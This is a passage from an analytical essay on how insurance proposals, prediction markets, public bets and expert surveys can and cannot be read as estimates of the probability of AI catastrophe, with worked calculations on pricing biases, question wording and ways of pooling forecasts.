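Trout, Koyejo and colleagues expect private insurers to provide virtually no cover for AI disasters that cost more than about $50 billion. Catastrophe bonds could put a market price on part of this risk. They pay investors high interest, but investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Someone would first have to assess the danger for investors, who know much less about it than AI companies do.

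*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government require developers to pay a fee, based on risk, for each training run above a set amount of computing power. A government agency would estimate the damage from various disasters, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would supply the probabilities. The fees could help pay for safety research.

The survey would reward answers with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and also predict how others will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted. In the standard version, this part of the reward is the logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share. If 30% of experts put the risk above 1% and the typical prediction was 20%, that answer scores ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.41. The other answer, with a share of 70% against a predicted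 80%, scores −0.13. In theory, people who expect most others to be honest do best by answering honestly.

Developers would still benefit from understating the danger, because their fees depend on it. Trout suggests ignoring each developer's answers when calculating its own fee, but a developer could then raise its rivals' fees by overstating the risk. Independent experts would therefore have to make up the great majority of respondents.

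The resulting premium would be an official estimate even if the survey worked perfectly. Suppose the agency puts the damage from a disaster at $5 trillion and the experts give a training run a 0.01% chance of causing it, so the fee is $500 million. An analyst who divides the fee by $5 trillion only recovers the 0.01% from the experts' survey. If the agency had put the damage at $500 billion, the fee would have been $50 million at the same probability.

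In a market, an insurer that thought $500 million was too much could offer the cover for less, and would lose its own money if it was wrong. Under the proposal, developers could not refuse the cover and no competitor could undercut the price. The experts would earn rewards based on how their answers compared with other people's, whether or not a disaster happened, so they would lose nothing from a mistake most of them shared.

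A government can set an insurance premium without estimating the probability of harm. The US government's scheme for nuclear accidents charged each plant a fixed rate per unit of maximum power output, so careful and careless operators with equally large plants paid the same. Fees under Trout's proposal would at least change with expert opinion. But a higher fee would show that experts had become more worried only if the agency had kept its damage estimates, its questions and its choice of experts the same.

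## Reading prediction markets and bets

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a "yes" share costs 5 cents, most commentators report a 5% probability. Anyone who thinks that is too high can buy a "no" share, which costs about 95 cents and pays $1 if the event does not happen. The contract defines the event and fixes the payout, so an analyst does not have to assume how large the loss would be if the event happened. But the price may still differ from the probability, and the difference can be very large for a distant or fatal event.

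### When a price equals a belief

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, give conditions under which the price equals the traders' average belief. Suppose a trader with wealth *y* believes the event has probability *q*. If the trader's risk aversion is 1, the number of "yes" shares the trader buys at price *π* is

*x* = *y* · (*q* − *π*) / [*π* · (1 − *π*)]

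where a negative number means selling. Purchases must equal sales, so these amounts add up to zero. If wealth is unrelated to beliefs, that happens only when *π* is the average of all the *q*'s. Three equally rich traders who believe 1%, 2% and 12% will therefore settle on a price of 5 cents, although two of them consider it far too high. If the most worried trader owns half the money and the others a quarter each, the price is 6.75 cents.

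Another condition is that the event affects traders' wealth only through the contract. AI harms don't meet this condition, because people who would be poorer after a disaster want the contract as insurance and will pay the risk weight on top of the probability.

Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, showed that a price reveals little about traders' average belief if they don't mind risk and bet everything they have. At 5 cents, a dollar buys 20 "yes" shares but only about 1.05 "no" shares. The number of shares on each side must match, so 5% of the money must be on "yes". The price therefore shows only that 5% of traders, weighted by money, believe the probability is above 5%. If those traders believe it is just over 5% and the rest consider the event impossible, the average belief is about 0.25%. If they are certain the event will happen and the rest believe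 the probability is just under 5%, the average is about 9.75%. For any price *π*, the average lies between *π*² and 2*π* − *π*².

Wolfers and Zitzewitz call this a worst case. They found that with ordinary risk aversion and moderate disagreement, the price was usually within a percentage point of the average belief. An error of one point matters little for an election contract at 55 cents, but a great deal for a catastrophe whose true probability is 2%. Contracts on catastrophes would also trade near $0 or $1, where Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that the gap tends to be largest.

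### Contracts that settle in ten years

Suppose a contract pays if an AI disaster kills a million people within ten years, and everyone agrees that the probability is 2%. Traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere. A "no" share pays $1 in ten years with 98% probability, so it is worth

0.98 / 1.04^10 = 66 cents

Suppose a market on an AI harm settles in ten years, a winning share pays $1, the true probability of the harm is 2%, and traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere. A "yes" share is worth 0.02 / 1.04^10, or 1.4 cents, and a "no" share is worth 0.98 / 1.04^10, or 66 cents. If a few enthusiasts push the "yes" price to 20 cents, a "no" share costs about 80 cents, so traders who know the true probability cannot profit by buying "no" and holding it until settlement. They have no reason to do so until "yes" reaches 34 cents, so the price can stay at ten times the true probability.

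If *p* is the true probability and *d* is today's value of a dollar guaranteed at settlement, traders have no reason to correct a price between *p* · *d* and 1 − (1 − *p*) · *d*. The width of this range is 1 − *d*, whatever the probability. Prices within it can be too low as well as too high. For example, if the true probability were 20% and *d* were 0.675, the range would start at 13.5 cents.

Interest on deposits narrows the range. Suppose the platform invests the dollar the two sides have paid in and gives the winner the interest too. In the table, the probability is still 2% and the return available elsewhere is still 4%.

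| Years to settlement | Interest on deposits | Most that "yes" is worth | "Yes" price at which "no" is worth buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1.9 cents | 5.8 cents |
| 5 | none | 1.6 cents | 19.5 cents |
| 10 | none | 1.4 cents | 33.8 cents |
| 10 | 2% | 1.6 cents | 19.3 cents |
| 10 | 3% | 1.8 cents | 11.0 cents |
| 10 | 4% | 2.0 cents | 2.0 cents |

The price of a bet on human extinction cannot measure its probability, even if the market pays interest on stakes. A "yes" share is worthless to its owner because nobody can collect the winnings. A "no" share pays $1 in every future in which anyone is alive to spend it, as a safe bond does. If bonds yield 4% a year, a trader should therefore prefer a ten-year "no" share to a ten-year bond whenever the share costs less than 1 / 1.04^10, or 68 cents. As with a credit spread, this holds whether the trader puts the chance of extinction at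 1% or 50%. Any "yes" price from zero to 32 cents can persist if the market pays no interest, but the price should be zero if it pays 4%, however likely extinction is.

Some traders might still buy "yes" hoping to sell it at a higher price when others become more worried. The price would then reflect guesses about other traders' future fears, which are only loosely connected to the risk.

### Longshots on Kalshi and Polymarket

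Most serious AI harms would be longshots, the betting term for unlikely outcomes. Bettors have often overpaid for longshots and underpaid for favourites, and this bias seems to be worse when settlement is further away. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) cites an earlier study of the InTrade exchange that found the bias in contracts far from closing but not in those about to close. The study attributed this to traders discounting distant payouts.

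Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured the pattern across 353 million trades on Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain. Leaving aside any general tilt towards "yes" or "no", Le's model is

true odds = (odds implied by the price)^*b*

so *b* is 1 if prices match outcomes and above 1 if they are too close to 50%. On Kalshi, *b* averaged 0.99 in the last hour before closing and 1.32 more than a month before. For political contracts more than a month from closing it was 1.73. A price of 10 cents implies odds of 1 to 9, which an exponent of 1.32 turns into a probability of 5.2% and an exponent of 1.73 into 2.2%. An analyst who wants to correct the price of an AI contract has to decide which kind of contract it resembles, and neither exponent comes from contracts with ten years to run.

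Bürgi and colleagues studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts up to April 2025, using prices from the last ten days of trading. Even this close to settlement, buyers who paid less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. If that loss rate applied to a 5-cent contract, the event would happen less than about 2% of the time. Modest disagreement among traders and a slight tendency to overestimate small probabilities are enough to reproduce the pattern. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, likewise found that Kalshi traders bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly settle "no". A market on an AI disaster would probably attract the same kind of betting.

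The results for Polymarket are less clear. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed 588 million trades up to March 2026. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19% of the money spent, though the margin of error includes zero. Counting every contract equally gave an average loss of 6%, while first grouping related contracts by event gave an average gain of 4%. In the technology category, the closest to AI, purchases below 10 cents lost about 20% whether weighted by money spent or by contract, but only the loss weighted by contract was statistically significant.

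Buyers can lose money on average even when prices understate the probabilities. When every contract counted equally, the longshots on Polymarket came true 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied, yet their buyers had an average loss. Suppose one contract costs 1 cent and has a true probability of 0.5%, and another costs 9 cents and has a true probability of 10%. The first loses 50% on average and the second gains 11%, so a buyer who spends the same amount on each loses 19% on average. But the prices understate the probabilities by an average of 0.25 percentage points. For inferring the probability of harm, the error in percentage points is a better guide than buyers' returns, and on Polymarket it was small in either direction.

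### Trading on AI in 2026

Very little of the money in prediction markets is bet on AI. In Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's data, which cover more than three years, technology contracts of all kinds made up 1.1% of the money spent on Polymarket, or $260 million. Sport made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume, according to *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

Some AI contracts concern financial harm. On 10 October 2026, Polymarket traders put a 6% chance on the "AI bubble" bursting before the end of the year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). With less than three months to settlement, waiting for the payout would cost a buyer of "no" only about a cent, so the distant-settlement problem hardly applies. But like Oracle's credit default swaps, the contract could gain value because AI falls short of expectations.

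Thin trading makes small probabilities even less precise. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had attracted $319,365 in trades when it displayed a 1.5% chance that the company would be worth less than $1.25 trillion. By comparison, Polymarket took more than $529 million in bets on whether and when the United States would strike Iran, according to The Nation's *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything*. A "yes" share in the Anthropic outcome then cost 2.4 cents and a "no" share 99.4 cents, so anyone who thought the probability was between 0.6% and 2.4% had no reason to trade. The displayed 1.5% was just the midpoint of that fourfold range.

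The exchange may also refuse to pay. Kalshi took $54 million in bets on when Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, would leave office. After air strikes killed him in February 2026, it cancelled the bets and refunded the stakes, explaining that it did not allow betting on death. A contract on a deadly AI disaster could be cancelled too. If the disaster has a 5% probability and traders see an even chance that the exchange would respond by refunding stakes, a "yes" share is worth 2.6 cents instead of 5, ignoring interest.

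### Betting on something survivable

Traders can collect their winnings if the contract concerns a smaller harm, such as an AI incident that kills 10,000 people. But somebody then has to guess how much less likely extinction is, because the market price doesn't measure that. If the price implies a 5% probability of the smaller harm, and the guess is that extinction is between a fifth and a hundredth as likely, the probability of extinction is anywhere from 1% to 0.05%.

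People can also bet on AI's effect on the economy. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and the investor Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). Both sides break even at a probability of 60/300, or 20%. But an extra dollar is worth less to people who are richer. If everyone is 15% richer after the boom and relative risk aversion is 2, a dollar is worth 1/1.15², or about 76 cents, so MacAskill's side needs a probability of about 25% to break even.

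Bryan Caplan, an economist sceptical of AI doom, has a $5,000 bet with Holden Karnofsky, who expects AI to transform the world economy but is unsure whether for better or worse. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins if either kind of dramatic change happens by the end of 2044. The bet, like the level of interest rates, therefore does not show whether to expect abundance or disaster.

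Conditional markets are another remedy. The exchange refunds every trade unless a stated condition holds, so the price estimates the probability of the event given the condition. One market might cover a deadly AI incident if Congress requires licences for large training runs, and another the same incident if it doesn't. The difference between the prices may not show whether licences would help, because Congress may be more likely to require them when the danger is already obvious. Incidents could then be more common with licences even if licences prevent some of them. Traders also have to tie up money in a market that may end in refunds.

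People who fear extinction could instead bet that protective laws will pass, since they would be more likely to survive and enjoy the winnings if they were right. Suppose a trader gives a law a 20% chance of passing, and puts the chance of survival at 90% with the law and 50% without it. Compared with a safe bond, a "yes" share is worth

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 31 cents

The price would also be 31 cents if the chances of survival were 9% with the law and 5% without it. An analyst could infer from such a price that traders think the law would improve the odds of survival, but not how likely extinction is. An analyst who read the price as a 31% chance that the law passes would also overestimate that chance.

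### Bets paid in advance

Someone who bets that humanity will go extinct can benefit from winning if the other side pays first. Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the terms of the best-known example. Caplan paid Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to destroy humanity, $100 in early 2017. Yudkowsky must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, unless unaligned AI ends the world before 1 January 2030.

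This is a loan that the borrower repays only if the world survives. Let *r* be the real interest rate that Yudkowsky would accept on an ordinary loan if he had no fear of doom. Over 13 years, he breaks even if the probability of doom is

*P* = 1 − (1 + *r*)^13 / 2

*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a similar bet with Greg Colburn. In 2026, Caplan paid Colburn $250 in return for an inflation-adjusted $500 on the same 2030 date as the earlier bet. The table lists the bet's length as four years, although it is actually slightly shorter.

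| Real rate the borrower would accept without doom | Break-even probability, Yudkowsky | Break-even probability, Colburn |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 38% |

If the interest rate without doom is zero, the first bet implies an annual hazard of 5.2% and the second 15.9%. But that rate is itself an assumed baseline. Caplan regards the first bet mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5% a year, because at that rate $100 would double by 2030 anyway.

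The break-even figures also hold only if the borrower has no better way to get the money. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 from a bank at a real rate of 3%, he would owe $147 in 2030 instead of $200, and nothing after extinction in either case. The bank loan would be cheaper regardless of how likely he thought doom was. A borrower who accepts Caplan's terms may therefore lack access to cheap credit, or may value the publicity. Similarly, a lender who doubts that the borrower will repay will ask for a higher return, even if doom seems impossible to the lender.

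The terms also define the end of the world narrowly. Yudkowsky loses if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, so he would owe $200 even after a disaster that killed 99% of humanity. Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world. So neither break-even probability is an estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe in general.

### Metaculus and Manifold

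Two popular forecasting sites operate without real money. Forecasters on Metaculus state probabilities and earn points for accuracy, while traders on Manifold bet with play money. The lack of real money need not make their forecasts less accurate. Wolfers and Zitzewitz entered prices from a real-money exchange and a play-money exchange separately in a 2003 contest to predict American football games. The two entries finished seventh and ninth among almost 2,000 contestants.

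A question about human extinction can never reward a forecaster who predicted it, because forecasters receive points only if humanity survives. They also can't learn from repeated results, as they can from hundreds of football games a year. Answering zero therefore maximises their score. Those who honestly give a higher probability lose only a few points, and many probably ignore the loss, but the scoring does nothing to correct forecasters who are careless or want to make a statement. Play-money markets have a further problem, because a trader who ties up play money until 2070 cannot use it on questions that settle next month.

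The wording of a question matters at least as much as the incentives. In one snapshot of a Metaculus question, 368 forecasters gave a median probability of 35% that a global catastrophe, *if* one occurs, will be due to a failure of AI, according to Tamay in *Ragnarök Question Series*. To get the probability of an AI catastrophe, the 35% must be multiplied by the chance that a global catastrophe occurs at all. The result is 3.5% if that chance is 10%, and 0.7% if it is 2%.

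A Manifold question asks whether an AI-related disaster will kill a million people or cause $1 trillion of damage before 2070. The fall in technology shares after DeepSeek released R1 cost investors roughly $1 trillion. Whoever wrote the question presumably meant something worse than a fall in share prices, but traders have to price the chance that whoever settles it will count such a loss as a disaster.

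A question can also stop being useful once its forecast nears 100%. The Metaculus forecast for human-level AI before 2040, which Andrews and Farboodi used as a second measure of AI news, has been above 95% since 2023. News that is twice as likely if human-level AI will arrive by then as if it won't doubles the odds. That raises a forecast of 50% to 67%, but a forecast of 95% only to 97.4%, and ordinary day-to-day changes can easily hide the smaller move. Measuring changes in odds avoids this problem but magnifies rounding, because a move from 98% to 99% also roughly doubles the odds. A question about the year of arrival works better, since its median can keep moving.

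A minimum price can prevent a market from reflecting changes in the probability of an unlikely harm. Kalshi's contracts trade in whole cents from 1 to 99, so a contract on a harm with a probability of 0.1% cannot trade below 1 cent. If the probability rose fivefold to 0.5%, 1 cent would still be too high, and traders would have no reason to change the price.

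## Reading expert surveys and forecasting panels

A survey asks experts for a harm's probability directly, so the analyst doesn't need to assume a loss or a risk weight. Surveys still have unstable baselines, because the same person may answer differently if the wording changes, a new law seems likely, or "AI" has come to mean a more capable system than it did the year before.

### The main surveys and panels

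*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. A random group of 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. These answers are now three years old. The team ran another wave in 2024, but Grace's *FAQ* still described its results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

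The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were roughly half experts and half superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about geopolitics and the economy. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Rose Hadshar reports that the AI experts' final median forecast of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

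The organisers of the tournament now run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the panel's answers from May and June 2026. The organisers of a February 2026 summit on existential risk also polled attendees, who included many leaders of AI safety organisations. The 59 attendees who let their answers be published gave a median of 25%.

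| Respondents | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | none | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | the same | 100 years | 5% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | the same | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 12% |
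| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | the same | 2100 | 2.13% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | the same, if AI progress is slow up to 2030 | 2100 | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | the same, if AI progress is rapid up to 2030 | 2100 | 10% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |

The 25% covers nuclear war and every other cause as well as AI, so it is not strictly an estimate of AI risk. It also includes futures in which nobody dies. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

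### How wording changes the answer

The tournament's AI experts considered a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity four times as likely as extinction. Answers to a question that covers both extinction and disempowerment therefore leave the analyst very uncertain about the probability of extinction alone. Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the researchers' 5% refers to literal extinction, but suspects that the share is low. If that share were a fifth, the typical researcher would put extinction at about 1%.

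Adding a deadline made less difference. With a limit of 100 years, the researchers' mean was 14.4% instead of 16.2%, and the median was still 5%. But a third random group, asked for the probability that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, had a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. The groups' answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause that outcome. The gap between 19.4% and 16.2% is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. Perhaps mentioning a mechanism made the disaster easier to imagine.

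Answers about timing depended even more on how the question was worded. Grace and colleagues asked half of the researchers how many years it would take to reach a given probability of human-level AI, and the other half how probable it was within a given number of years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Researchers also expected machines to be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but not every *occupation* until 2116, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks.

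In an earlier experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million. The lower estimates came from people who saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that the same effect explains the researchers' median of 5%, because someone rounding 0.0001% would write 0% or 1%. This is a good argument about the median, but it doesn't show which format produces more accurate estimates.

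Some survey questions cannot yield a probability. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% of the national security professionals surveyed felt that the probability of an AI catastrophe was at or above their own threshold for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. That 61% would include both someone who sees a 1% risk and tolerates 0.5% and someone who sees a 30% risk and tolerates 20%.

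### Arrival and harm

For advanced AI to cause a catastrophe by some date, it must exist by then and it must do the harm. Leaving aside disasters from weaker systems,

*P*(harm by the date) = *P*(advanced AI by the date) × *P*(harm if it arrives)

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) estimates the first factor. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. These figures imply about a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of AGI by 2050.

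Suppose an expert thinks that AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by then. The expert's estimate of the risk of an AGI catastrophe by 2050 is therefore 4%. After a year of impressive new models, the expert raises the probability of AGI by 2050 to 80%, which brings the risk estimate to 8%. A newspaper could truthfully report that the expert's estimate of the risk had doubled, even though the expert considers AGI exactly as dangerous as before.

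Changes in expected timelines should have little effect on answers to questions without a deadline, since most researchers expect advanced AI eventually. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers came to expect advanced AI sooner without considering it more dangerous. The date by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but their median probability of extinction or disempowerment, with no deadline, stayed at 5%. When they assumed that such machines would exist, their mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

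The same breakdown helps explain the tournament's disagreement. In a follow-up survey, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100, assuming AGI arrives by 2070.

| | Risk of extinction from AI by 2100 | Risk of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | First figure divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% | 23% |
| AI experts | 2% | 6% | 33% |

If only AGI that arrives by 2070 could cause extinction, the last column would be each group's implied chance that it arrives by then. Those chances are fairly close. When both groups assume that AGI arrives, the gap between their extinction estimates narrows only from ninefold to sixfold, so they disagree mainly about how dangerous AGI would be. The calculation is rough because the follow-up question defined extinction less precisely and did not require that AI cause it.

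Arrival and harm are not independent either. The panel's experts gave a 2% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if it matches or surpasses the best humans by then. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. Ignoring the possibilities in between, an expert who sees a 20% chance of rapid progress should give a total of

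0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

and one who sees a 60% chance should give 6.8%.

Analysts should multiply each respondent's chance of arrival by that respondent's chance of harm before taking the median. Suppose three experts put the chance of arrival at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance of harm if it arrives at 2%, 10% and 20%. Multiplying the two medians gives 5%, but the experts' individual products are 1.8%, 5% and 2%, with a median of 2%.

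### Who answers

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. Before the event at Harvard University, the audience answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' median. The audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the difference. But the adapted question also included the added word "unimpeded", and AI had advanced for more than two years since the researchers replied.

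About 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. If researchers with this level of concern were twice as likely to reply as the others, 41% of respondents would correspond to 26% of all the researchers contacted.

There is good evidence that the bias was smaller than this. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5%. Researchers who had studied in Asia replied less often but gave higher probabilities, which biases the result in the opposite direction. The 5% is therefore a fair description of what AI researchers believed in 2023. It is less clear whether they were well placed to judge. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk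 and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts knew little about the core concepts of AI safety.

Two panels can give different forecasts because their members differ, even if no expert has changed their mind. In 2022, the tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100. In 2026, the panel's experts gave 10%, even assuming rapid progress. AI advanced so quickly in those four years that experts are unlikely to have become less worried. The tournament's experts were probably an unusually worried group. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and the effective altruism movement has long treated extinction from AI as a priority.

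Following the same people solves this problem. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters on the panel twice rated, on a ten-point scale, the impact they expected AI to have by 2040. The experts' average rose by 0.20 points and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Individual forecasters can also reverse themselves, and an analyst who compares only their first and last forecasts would miss the changes in between. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) notes that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the researchers behind *AI 2027*, moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

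### What respondents assume about policy and AI

Most questions leave respondents to guess how governments will react. Suppose an expert puts the risk at 20% without strict regulation and 5% with it. If they think strict regulation has a 20% chance of passing, their overall forecast is 17%. If they raise that chance to 80%, the forecast falls to 8%. A government that took the 8% as a reason to drop its plans would push the risk back towards 20%.

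The policy that forecasters assume when they estimate risk can change within weeks. In the survey that ended on 10 June 2026, the panel's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not resolve the survey question, because Anthropic had already released both models, but anyone answering a risk question after the order would have had a different policy in mind.

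The meaning of "advanced AI" also varies between surveys. The researchers' date of 2047, from the 2023 survey, is for machines that do every task, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people. The panel's date of 2050 is for AGI that only has to beat strong professionals at most of the non-physical tasks in their jobs, and may cost up to five times as much as they do. The panel gave the easier milestone a later date, so the two forecasts conflict more than they seem to.

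### Pooling the answers

A group's combined forecast depends on how the analyst combines the individual answers. Suppose five experts give 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The median is 5% and the mean is 13.2%. To find the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability *p* to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root. The result is odds of 0.036, or a probability of 3.5%. The table shows how each measure changes when one expert changes their answer.

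| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 5% | 13.2% | 3.5% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 5% | 13.2% | 0.9% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10%, 50% | 2% | 12.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 90% | 5% | 21.2% | 5.3% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest estimate, while the geometric mean is very sensitive to the lowest and falls to zero if any expert answers exactly zero. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are, which protects it from careless replies but also discards the views of anyone with a good reason for an unusual answer.

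The best method depends on why the experts disagree. If one of the five has the right model and nobody knows which, the probability is the mean, 13.2%. If all five see the same evidence and make random errors in judging it, the median or the geometric mean will usually be closer. Publishing the whole distribution lets readers choose. For the AI researchers, the median of 5% and the 19-percentage-point range of the middle half of answers are more informative together than either average.

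### Experts who read each other

Averaging many answers reduces error only if the errors are at least partly independent. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* respondents contain as much information as

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1) · *ρ*]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, the summit's 59 respondents are worth 3.2 independent experts. The 2,778 researchers would be worth only 3.3, because the number can never exceed 1/*ρ*.

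People who work in the same field share many sources of error because they read the same essays and cite the same published estimates. Some of the summit's attendees answered after reading memos that other attendees wrote for the event, although the organisers think many answered beforehand.

Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence when they have read the same sources. Suppose two people start at 1%, and each finds independent evidence that raises their estimate to 5%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by about 5.2, so someone who learns of both should multiply the odds twice, which gives about 21.5%. If both people instead moved to 5% because they read the same article, the combined estimate should stay at 5%. The survey would show two answers of 5% in both cases.

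A Delphi study shows participants the group's answers and lets them revise their own, so their final answers partly depend on one another by design. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. If the risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95^24, or 71%. If they would all happen together or not at all, it would be 5%. Readers cannot tell from the separate estimates for each risk which of these cases is closer to the truth.

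The tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's long-range forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring, because forecasts for 2100 could not yet be checked against outcomes. Those who scored best also gave lower risk estimates. The best-scoring fifth of the AI experts, only five people, gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100. Hadshar warns that superforecasters may have scored well because they belong to a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, add that participants in any future tournament will be able to use the published medians as an obvious guess at what others will say. Their answers could then converge without any new evidence.

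Discussion does not always bring forecasts closer together. After the tournament changed few minds, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them look for the reasons. The worried group put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. If opinions are similar within each camp and this different between them, a survey's average depends largely on the share of respondents from each camp.

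### Forecasts that have since resolved

The outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts and shows that both groups badly underestimated AI progress.

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
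| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes were not independent, because language models improved faster than expected, which affected all of them. Treating them as a single observation gives odds of about 3 to 1 in favour of the experts, compared with about 65 to 1 from multiplying the four ratios between the groups as if the outcomes were independent. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule of predicting no change, but taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

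Later forecasts about mathematics vary widely. In 2023, researchers gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. By 2025, a quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at about 81%, and another quarter put it at about 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). If AI solves one by then, the result will favour the optimistic quarter by 81 to 30, or 2.7 to 1; if it doesn't, the result will favour the pessimistic quarter by 70 to 19, or 3.7 to 1. At least one more recent forecast looks too slow. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert expected AI's time horizon, the length of software task it completes 80% of the time, to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before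 the survey closed.

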